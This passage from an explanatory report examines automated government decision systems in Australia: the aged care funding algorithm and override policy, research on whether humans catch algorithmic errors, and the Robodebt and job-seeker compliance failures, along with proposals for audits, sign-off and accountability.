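The figure covers only people who asked for a review and received a result, so it does not show that the algorithm gets most cases wrong. About 800 people had already requested a review by April. If both counts cover the same kind of review, the 224 results are at most 28% of the requests, and reviewers may have finished the simplest cases first.

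If the tool had classified 100,000 people by then and reviewers were always right, three very different error rates could each have produced 132 changed decisions and 92 affirmed ones, as the table shows.

| Assumed error rate | People with a wrong decision | Share of them who won a review | Share of everyone else who lost one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 13.2% | 0.09% |
| 5% | 5,000 | 2.6% | 0.10% |
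| 30% | 30,000 | 0.4% | 0.13% |

The 1% error rate looks unlikely, because it would mean that more than one in eight people with a wrong result had already won a review. In Michigan, where fraud findings carried heavy penalties, claimants took only about 7% of them through appeals. But the review figures can't be used to tell whether the rate is 5% or 30%, and they leave out people placed a level too high.

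A decision changed on review may not reflect an error in the algorithm. If reviewers must apply the same rules, they will assign the same level to the same answers. Most changes would then have to come from new evidence, a correction to the assessor's answers or a procedural fault. In that case, even if reviews changed no decisions, that wouldn't show that the scores were fair, because reviewers would have had no power to question them.

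A re-decision audit would measure the error rate. Without seeing the tool's results, independent clinicians would reassess a random sample of people, whether or not they had complained, and decide how much support each person needed. With 400 people and an error rate of 10%, the margin of error would be about three percentage points. The clinicians would have to visit within weeks of the original assessment, because a frail person's needs can change quickly. They would also need to agree beforehand on what each level of support is meant to provide, or the audit would mostly measure how generous they were.

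### The case for consistency

The government mainly argues that aged care funding is limited and that a standard method shares it fairly. In its talking points for assessment organisations, the Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing described the algorithm as a way to allocate funding consistently according to clinical need. Senator Anita Green, speaking for the government, warned that "unfettered discretion" for assessors could undermine fairness and slow access to care.

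The Council of Elders (2026), a group of older people who advise the government, noted that unequal treatment was common under the previous arrangements. Assessors who meet a distressed family also have good reasons to raise a person's support level and few to lower it. When the budget is fixed, raising one person's level leaves less money for people the assessor never meets. An increase of one level can cost A$20,000 a year, nearly enough to fund two people at level 1. As of 30 June 2026, more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help.

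A generous override may take less from others than the government suggests if money isn't what limits care. Rebekha Sharkie, a member of parliament for the minor party Centre Alliance, said that the government had underspent by A$1.4 billion in the last financial year. The aged care minister, Sam Rae, attributed the underspending to providers' lack of capacity. People would still compete for the same carers, however. Under-assessment also causes harm. The Inspector-General of Aged Care's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the tool among the features of the programme that too often accelerate people's decline.

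The algorithm always produces the same level from the same answers, but two assessors may record different answers for the same person. The Council of Elders reported that inconsistent training was leading to differing assessments. If ten answers mattered to the result and two assessors had an independent 95% chance of agreeing on each, they would agree on all ten only about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Many of the differences wouldn't change the level, but near a boundary a single answer could.

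Preventing overrides may also lead assessors to adjust their answers to get the level they think is right. An assessor who can't change level 3 to level 4 might describe the person as a little frailer than they are. An evaluator would then find no disagreement between the assessor and the software, and the record of the person's health would be wrong. The department could look for this by checking whether assessors often revise their answers just before submitting them, and whether scores cluster just above the boundaries between levels.

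Evaluators can measure consistency by sending two assessors separately to the same people and comparing the resulting levels. If a quarter of those people get different levels from the two assessments, the tool has not delivered the consistency that the government uses to justify the restriction.

### Do people catch software's mistakes?

Ben Green argues against relying on overrides in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examines 41 policies that call for people to oversee such algorithms and argues that people can't reliably do what the policies expect. They often follow an algorithm's bad advice and reject its good advice. He also argues that requiring human oversight makes faulty tools look safe, so agencies adopt them without fixing them. He proposes that, before using a tool, agencies show that it is suitable for the decision, produce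 evidence that the planned oversight works, and submit both to democratic review.

Green's argument does not support Australia's approach. Green's standard requires evidence that the algorithm assigns the right levels before it is used, whether or not assessors can override the result. The department removed the official's judgement but began using the algorithm without published evidence of this kind.

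Some experiments are more encouraging about how officials treat advice. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. They tested for automation bias, which means relying too much on an algorithm despite warning signs from other sources. Participants received the same advice from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with contradictory information. They didn't follow the algorithm more than the expert, including in the third experiment, whose participants were civil servants.

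The comparison with an expert does not show whether people defer too much to both the expert and the algorithm. The decisions were also hypothetical, and participants had no queue of cases waiting. Caseworkers under pressure may behave differently. In the Los Angeles trial, wrong chatbot suggestions misled caseworkers even on easy questions.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also looked for selective adherence, in which people follow advice more readily when it fits their stereotypes. They found it in the second experiment but not among the civil servants, who took part soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had wrongly pursued families over childcare benefits. The researchers suggest that the scandal had made the civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect might return as memories fade. In aged care, assessors might accept a low level for a person who seems uncomplaining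 and override the same level for someone whose daughter is a doctor.

Evidence from real decisions is mixed too. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova studied staff who screen calls about possible child abuse. A technical fault had given some cases the wrong risk score. Staff were less likely to follow the score in those cases, even though some overrides required a supervisor's approval. They evidently noticed something in the file that the faulty score didn't reflect, as supporters of the Australian bill hope assessors would.

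The results for American judges were much worse. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that 90% of judges making bail decisions did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of their overrides were no better than random. An average over all the judges would hide the other 10%, who beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness, apparently because they made better use of information it didn't have.

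*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people. The case for letting trained assessors override Australia's algorithm therefore depends on whether they judge care needs better than it does. Assessors have the clear advantage of having met the person, but nobody has measured whether their judgments are better.

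### Measuring whether overrides help

An override rate doesn't show whether the overrides were sound, and neither does requiring officials to give reasons, unless somebody checks those reasons. The VA inspector general's May 2026 audit of VBA's rating software estimated that there were 9,900 bad overrides, or about 1,650 a month. That figure combines unwarranted overrides with those that lacked a valid justification. These faults call for different responses, because an unwarranted override replaced a result that should have stood, while one without a valid justification may still have reached the right result, though a later reviewer can't tell from the file.

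A useful record of an override would contain the software's result, the official's replacement, the version of the rules, and the official's reason. A short list of standard reasons, such as "the questions don't cover this condition" or "the person understated their needs", makes the records easy to count. A free-text note should add the particular fact that the official relied on. If the same reason appears hundreds of times, the rules probably have a fault, and correcting it would also help people whose assessors didn't override the result.

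The agency should then draw a random sample of overrides and have independent reviewers compare the software's result with the official's without knowing which is which, because they may otherwise favour their fellow professionals. It also needs a random sample of cases without an override, because an official who rarely overrides the software may be missing errors. The table gives an invented example with 10,000 decisions, in which the software gets 1,000 wrong and officials override 600.

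| What happened | Cases | Wrong before overrides | Wrong after overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official corrected a wrong result | 300 | 300 | 0 |
| Official replaced a wrong result with another wrong one | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Official left a wrong result alone | 650 | 650 | 650 |
| Official replaced a right result with a wrong one | 250 | 0 | 250 |
| Official left a right result alone | 8,750 | 0 | 0 |
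| Total | 10,000 | 1,000 | 950 |

Half of the overrides produced the right answer, but officials introduced almost as many errors as they removed, so the error rate fell only from 10% to 9.5%. A sample of overrides alone would also miss the 650 errors that officials did not override. Reviewers would need to read about 500 overrides to be confident that this small gain was real, using the same paired comparison that a panel could use for reserved tax cases.

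Counting results only as right or wrong loses information when there are eight funding levels. If the right level is 6, an official who moves someone from level 3 to level 5 is still wrong but has made the person's care much better. Reviewers should therefore also record how many dollars a year each result was above or below the right level. If nearly all overrides raise the level, the agency can estimate their cost and compare it with the unmet need they relieve.

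An agency should also break down the results by official and applicant group. The bail study suggests a few officials may account for most of the good overrides, and the agency could learn what they notice that others don't. A single assessor may make too few overrides in a year to judge, so the agency might have to pool several years or compare teams. Comparing applicant groups matters because an override policy can raise overall accuracy while mainly helping people who know how to argue.

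Australia's planned escalation route will not produce this evidence by itself. Assessors will choose which cases to send to the System Governor, so the share of results that change will have the same weakness as the 59%. The department could start collecting better data before the law changes. Every assessor could record the level they would have chosen and why, while the algorithm's result still determined the funding. Clinicians would then reassess random samples of the people whose assessors disagreed with the tool and of those whose assessors agreed. Anyone they found with too little support could go straight to the escalation route.

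## Robodebt and the question of who answers for a system

Australia's automated Robodebt scheme demanded money from welfare recipients who often didn't owe it. It ran from July 2015 to November 2019, and about 526,000 people received a debt notice, according to Information Age. A royal commission, a conduct inquiry and an anti-corruption investigation have since examined the people behind it. They reached different results, largely because they were looking for different kinds of fault.

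### From a yearly average to a debt

Australians on income support report their earnings every fortnight, and their payment depends on those earnings. The tax office holds a total for the whole year. Robodebt's software divided that total by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. If the average was higher, the Department of Human Services asked the person to prove that the reported figure was right. Anyone who couldn't do so received a demand for repayment. *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), a report by Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, describes these steps.

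Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost her job, and received A$550 a fortnight in benefits for the other half. She truthfully reported no earnings while on benefits. Her A$26,000 for the year averages A$1,000 a fortnight. Under a simplified income test, which takes 50 cents off the benefit for every dollar earned above A$100, the software would find that each payment had been too high by

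(1,000 − 100) × 0.5 = A$450

Over 13 fortnights, the department would demand A$5,850 from someone who owed nothing. If another person had earned the same A$26,000 while on benefits and hidden all of it, the true debt would be 13 × 550, or A$7,150, which is more than the software would calculate. The yearly total is consistent with both cases, so it can't show that any particular payment was wrong. LSJ, a legal magazine, reports this as the main legal objection, since Centrelink, the agency that pays benefits, had to be satisfied that the person was overpaid in the particular fortnight.

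Officials had used averages before Robodebt, but only as a last resort, after looking for better evidence. According to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024), Centrelink used to help people by obtaining payslips or bank statements under its legal powers. Under Robodebt, people had to find these themselves, for periods as far back as 2010–11. A former waiter whose employer had since closed might have had no way to do so. The proposal's expected savings of about A$1 billion, from some 867,000 checks, depended on officials no longer searching for evidence.

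Appeals did little to reveal the fault. *Automated States* (Bednarz and Zalnieriute, 2023) reports that tribunals corrected only 0.05% of robodebts, far below the 7% of fraud findings that claimants appealed in Michigan. The department paused the scheme in January 2017 after heavy public criticism, but the Commonwealth Ombudsman's investigation also missed the fault. The Ombudsman concluded that April that the scheme complied with the law, and the department resumed it. The scheme continued until the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process were unlawful.

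The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme reported in July 2023 that the averaging had produced inaccurate results and broken social security law. It also found that the scheme had caused at least three suicides, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*. A first class action settlement in 2020 included A$112 million in compensation for 400,000 people, or A$280 each on average. In June 2026 a court approved a further settlement, bringing the government's total cost to more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

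### What investigators could prove

The conduct inquiry judged 16 current and former officials, including former heads of agencies, against the public service's code of conduct. It found 97 breaches by 12 of them, ranging from 2 to 19 each. The code sets an objective standard, so the reviewers generally didn't have to prove intent. All 12 had failed to act with care and diligence, but only six had breached the duty to behave honestly and with integrity.

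Four of the 12 still worked for the public service and received penalties ranging from reprimands and fines to demotion. The law doesn't allow penalties for people who have left, but for five years they must disclose the finding if asked when applying for public service work. The APSC noted that some of them might have faced dismissal if they had stayed.

The Royal Commission had also referred six people to the NACC. Five were officials, and the sixth was Scott Morrison, who was social services minister in early 2015 and later became prime minister. In April 2024, the NACC decided to take no action. After complaints, the inspector who oversees the NACC found that its commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest involving one of the six. A new decision-maker reopened the matter, and investigators heard 39 witnesses in private over 35 days.

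In March 2026, the NACC published its findings that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell, a general manager in the Department of Human Services, had misled officials in the policy department in February 2015 by telling them the proposal would not involve averaging. Serena Wilson, a senior official in the policy department, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. The NACC found that the other four, including Morrison, had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

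| Proceeding | Question it had to answer | Result | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Royal Commission, 2023 | What happened, and why? | Scheme inaccurate and unlawful | Referrals to other bodies |
| Conduct inquiry, 2024 | Did officials meet the code's objective standard? | 12 of 16 did not | Penalties for four |
| NACC investigation, 2026 | Was there serious corruption, on the balance of probabilities? | Yes, for two of six | Public findings; both had retired |
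| Criminal prosecution | Was there an offence, beyond reasonable doubt? | NACC referred nobody | None |
| Class actions | What did the government owe? | Two settlements | Refunds and compensation from public funds |

The NACC did not refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors because there was too little admissible evidence. It can compel people to answer questions, but a criminal court couldn't use the key admissions the two made. An inquiry with these powers learns more about how a scheme went wrong, but some of the evidence it gathers can't be used to punish anyone.

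The NACC's findings are consistent with the conduct inquiry's. The deputy commissioner who led the investigation agreed with many of the Royal Commission's criticisms of "serious maladministration", but distinguished this from corruption. Carelessness was common and fairly easy to prove, but proving deceit required showing what a particular person knew on a particular day.

The Royal Commission thought Morrison must have known the final proposal was misleading, because he had signed an earlier briefing warning that averaging would need a change in the law. The NACC accepted his evidence that he saw no relevant inconsistency between the documents. The proposal was one of 51 in his portfolio's budget submission, and ministers treated a department head's signature as a guarantee that all issues had been resolved. The NACC reasoned that if Morrison had asked, the department head would probably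 have consulted Wilson, who would have consulted a colleague who by then believed the scheme was lawful.

A chain of signatures like this can involve very little checking. Suppose five people each have a 50% chance of noticing that a proposal is unlawful. If all five examine it independently, the chance that it gets through is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. If the first examines it and the other four rely on the first signature, the chance is 50%, though the file has five signatures either way.

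### Many hands

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. He argued for judging each person by what they contributed and by whether ignorance or compulsion excused them, rather than blaming whoever is at the top or the organisation as a whole. The Robodebt inquiries tried to do this, and the conduct inquiry reached a similar view of the problem. According to the APSC, "no person is singularly accountable" for the scheme, which went wrong through a combination of individual failures.

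Software adds another difficulty because it changes who makes the important choices. In *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002), Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis studied Dutch agencies that handled student grants and traffic fines. They found that as computers took over the cases, discretion moved from front-line staff to the people who designed the systems, such as legal policy staff and programmers. Before Robodebt, a compliance officer decided whether the evidence justified using an average. Under Robodebt, the designers made that choice once for everyone who couldn't prove their earnings.

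Front-line staff may still take the blame when a system fails. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares them to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the human operator nearest to a complex system is blamed for its failure even if that person had little control over it. One of Elish's examples is the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, after which attention centred on the pilots, although the design of the automated controls had contributed to their confusion. According to the Robodebt conduct inquiry, very senior officials showed a similar tendency, repeatedly blaming their peers, leaders and junior staff.

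The methods agencies use to appraise staff don't fit this kind of failure. A supervisor who finds mistakes in a caseworker's files can warn the caseworker, arrange training or move them to other work, and any of these may change the next decision. But if the department had removed any one of the 12 officials in 2016, the software would probably have gone on averaging incomes. Appraisers also have to decide whose mistake it was. A programmer who coded the rule exactly as instructed would pass an individual review, and so would a lawyer who correctly answered a question that left out the averaging. Even in Philadelphia, where one official had authorised all the claims, managers had allowed this to continue.

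Staff in the department's compliance branch developed the scheme on an unrealistic timetable, with what the NACC called a "profound ignorance" of social security law and without properly involving the department's lawyers. Reviewing any one person's work is unlikely to reveal such gaps because they lie between jobs.

### A law that changed and software that did not

Another Australian case had the same pattern without any finding of deceit. The Targeted Compliance Framework penalises job seekers who repeatedly fail to complete tasks such as attending appointments. Until April 2022, the government "must", by law, reduce or cancel the payments of anyone who had persistently failed without a reasonable excuse. Parliament then changed "must" to "may", so officials had to decide whether cancelling was appropriate. They might decide it wasn't if, for example, someone had missed a morning appointment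 but turned up that afternoon.

The software kept applying the old rule and cancelled a job seeker's payment as soon as an official recorded that the person had no reasonable excuse. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework* (2025) found that these cancellations were unlawful. They affected 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024, and another 45 people lost payments under a related provision after the first pause.

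The employment department's policy team, which gave instructions for the new law, thought its lawyers understood how the automated process worked, while the lawyers thought the policy team understood what the new wording would mean in practice. The government's explanation of the bill suggested that existing practice would continue. Neither the employment department nor Services Australia, formerly the Department of Human Services, changed the software, the procedures or the policies.

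Both agencies ran quality checks, but neither noticed that nobody had decided whether cancelling was appropriate. A reviewer should have seen this by comparing a single case with the amended law, but one who compared the cases with the old procedure would have passed all 964. VBA's checklist for automated death benefits had the same weakness.

This is an example of Elish's crumple zone. The record showed an official had considered the job seeker's excuse, so a person seemed to have made the decision. But the software gave that official no chance to exercise the discretion Parliament had created.

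In December 2025 the government set aside A$44 million, largely for human decision-makers who will consider each person's circumstances, according to The Point (2026). The same article reports that 604 people had received repayments totalling about A$873,000, or roughly A$1,445 each. People whose payments were cancelled had to wait four weeks before returning to benefits, and four weeks at the lowest rate of the job seekers' payment comes to A$1,430. The repayments therefore seem to replace the missed payments but cover little of any further loss, such as late fees or a lost tenancy. The Ombudsman's second report found the department's approach to putting things right neither fair nor reasonable. DEWR's *Secretary's statement in response to Ombudsman's report* (2025) accepted the recommendations and described some of them as a responsibility shared with Services Australia.

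### Ways to make somebody answerable

One remedy is to require someone to take formal responsibility for a system before it goes live. Finland adopted a version of this in legal amendments that took effect in May 2023. An agency can fully automate a decision only if the case needs no individual judgement or an official has already exercised that judgement. People must write the rules in advance, which excludes software that learns its own rules. Before using the system, the agency must test and document it and issue a formal decision to deploy it. Finland's constitution makes officials answerable for the lawfulness of what they do, and the deployment decision is a specific act to which that duty applies.

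Both Australian schemes would have had difficulty with the Finnish test, which requires that a decision involve no judgement. The Department of Human Services would have struggled to show this, because whether a yearly average proves anything about a given fortnight depends on how the person worked. The job seekers' software would have passed while the law used "must" but not once the wording became "may". Even then, somebody would have had to reopen the deployment decision in April 2022, and a sign-off from 2018 wouldn't have prompted that. A rule that every sign-off expires when the relevant law changes would be more useful than the original sign-off.

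Performance terms could give executives a personal reason to look for errors. In 2023, Australia's public service commission developed a performance framework for senior executives, covering behaviour and accountability as well as delivery, for use across the service by 2025. But such terms often reward what is easy to count. The conduct inquiry found that officials had been "celebrated and promoted for 'delivering'" policies, and the Philadelphia managers needed completed claims to meet their own targets. An executive's terms would have to include an error rate measured by someone outside the executive's control. Errors would also have to be found sooner than in Robodebt, where the conduct findings came nine years after the launch and most of the people involved had left.

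When a supplier builds or runs part of a system, the contract can settle in advance who has to test the system's rules against the law. In Michigan's litigation, the contractors argued that the agency had written the rules. But an agency can choose not to enforce a contract. The Royal Commission found that the Department of Human Services had paid the consulting firm PwC in full for a report on Robodebt that it never received. A contract for a report like this could require the supplier to send its findings to an outside auditor as well. The second Ombudsman report on job seekers similarly criticized the employment department for poorly monitoring the decisions of the private providers who deal with them.

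Public registers list the automated systems that agencies use, so outsiders know what to ask about. Britain has a recording standard for algorithms in government, and ministers there argued that existing measures made a proposed new law unnecessary, according to Computer Weekly's *Lords debate government approach to automated decision-making*. A register that only listed the system would have made little difference to Robodebt, because newspapers were already writing about the scheme at the end of 2016. The public did not have the policy department's 2014 legal advice, which warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law. A register that included each system's legal basis and latest measured error rate would have given critics something to test.

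### Australia's disclosure gap and its plans for 2026

Australia's privacy and information regulator reviewed the websites of 23 agencies that have legal authority to automate decisions. Only four disclosed that they did so, according to IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems*. Nine mentioned automation without confirming that they used it, ten didn't mention it, and none had published a policy. One agency stated that it did not use AI without human oversight, while its online portal automatically calculated fees. The statement could be true, because a fee calculator isn't necessarily AI, but it didn't disclose the calculator.

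From 10 December 2026, privacy policies must describe the kinds of significant decisions that computer programs make or substantially help to make. Mondaq's *Decisions In The Dark No More* explains that the duty also covers the personal information these programs use. The duty doesn't require anyone to report how accurate the programs are.

In July 2026, the federal government asked the Attorney-General to lead work on a framework for automated decisions in its agencies, as iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports. The Royal Commission had recommended such a framework three years earlier. The employment department had since postponed digital protections for job seekers so that they wouldn't conflict with the wider framework. Meanwhile, a disability support bill would allow computers to make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising discretion. Ed Santow,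 a former human rights commissioner, said such automated decisions would be harder to review.

Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced a bill on 7 September 2026 that would set mandatory rules without waiting for the government's framework. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), agencies would have to assess risks before automating, explain decisions to the people affected, and let officials override high-risk systems. The bill would also generally ban the automation of discretionary judgements, create a public register, and give the Ombudsman power to audit systems. Chaney's statement, *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), criticises the government's aged care fix for covering only results that are "clearly incorrect".

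The audit power may be the most valuable part. The Ombudsman learned of the job seekers' case when the department reported it, and in 2017 had to rely on what Robodebt's officials chose to hand over. An auditor who could run test cases through the software, or draw a random sample of decisions, would depend less on what officials disclose.

### Does an owner check, or only take the blame?

Australia has already tried something close to a named owner, with poor results. The 2022 law on job seekers required the head of the employment department to set out digital protections covering matters such as fairness, privacy and human rights, but gave no deadline. The department drafted the protections and consulted on them, but more than three years later it still hadn't issued them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman could name the office responsible for the failure, but job seekers had no more protection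 than before.

The same case also offers some evidence for having a clear owner. On 4 July 2024, the department's head used the authority of the office to pause cancellations, without waiting for a court or a royal commission. Robodebt had continued for more than two years after its own pause. But the Ombudsman found a significant delay between the discovery of the fault and the decision to stop, so having somebody with the power to act did not ensure prompt action.

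In the Robodebt case, the department head's signature on the 2015 proposal made others less likely to check it, because they treated it as proof that the checks had happened. Adding another owner's signature would probably have changed nothing. The NACC suggested requiring a written opinion from a competent independent lawyer, attached to the proposal that ministers see. It thought such advice would very likely have stopped the scheme from being approved without a change in the law. The opinion also gives signatories legal advice to read before they sign, and lets a later investigator find out whether they read it.

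Blame can also give owners a reason to hide faults and discourage audits, if they expect punishment for any error, and the officials who answered the Ombudsman in 2017 had a scheme to defend. It would be fairer, and probably more effective, to judge owners by what they did after a warning. An owner who commissions a re-decision audit, publishes a bad result and stops the system has done the job well, even though the system failed. Agencies could make this easier by having the auditor report to someone other than the owner, so that the owner can't suppress the result.

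An agency could test whether sign-off works without waiting for another scandal by planting faults, as researchers planted wrong answers in the Los Angeles chatbot trial. It would give each system owner a test copy in which one rule contradicts current law, and record whether the owner approves it. Half of the owners, chosen at random, would first have to obtain an independent legal opinion and a small re-decision audit, while the others would only sign. If the first group approved the faulty system much less often, that would show that the evidence required before sign-off matters more than having a named person sign.
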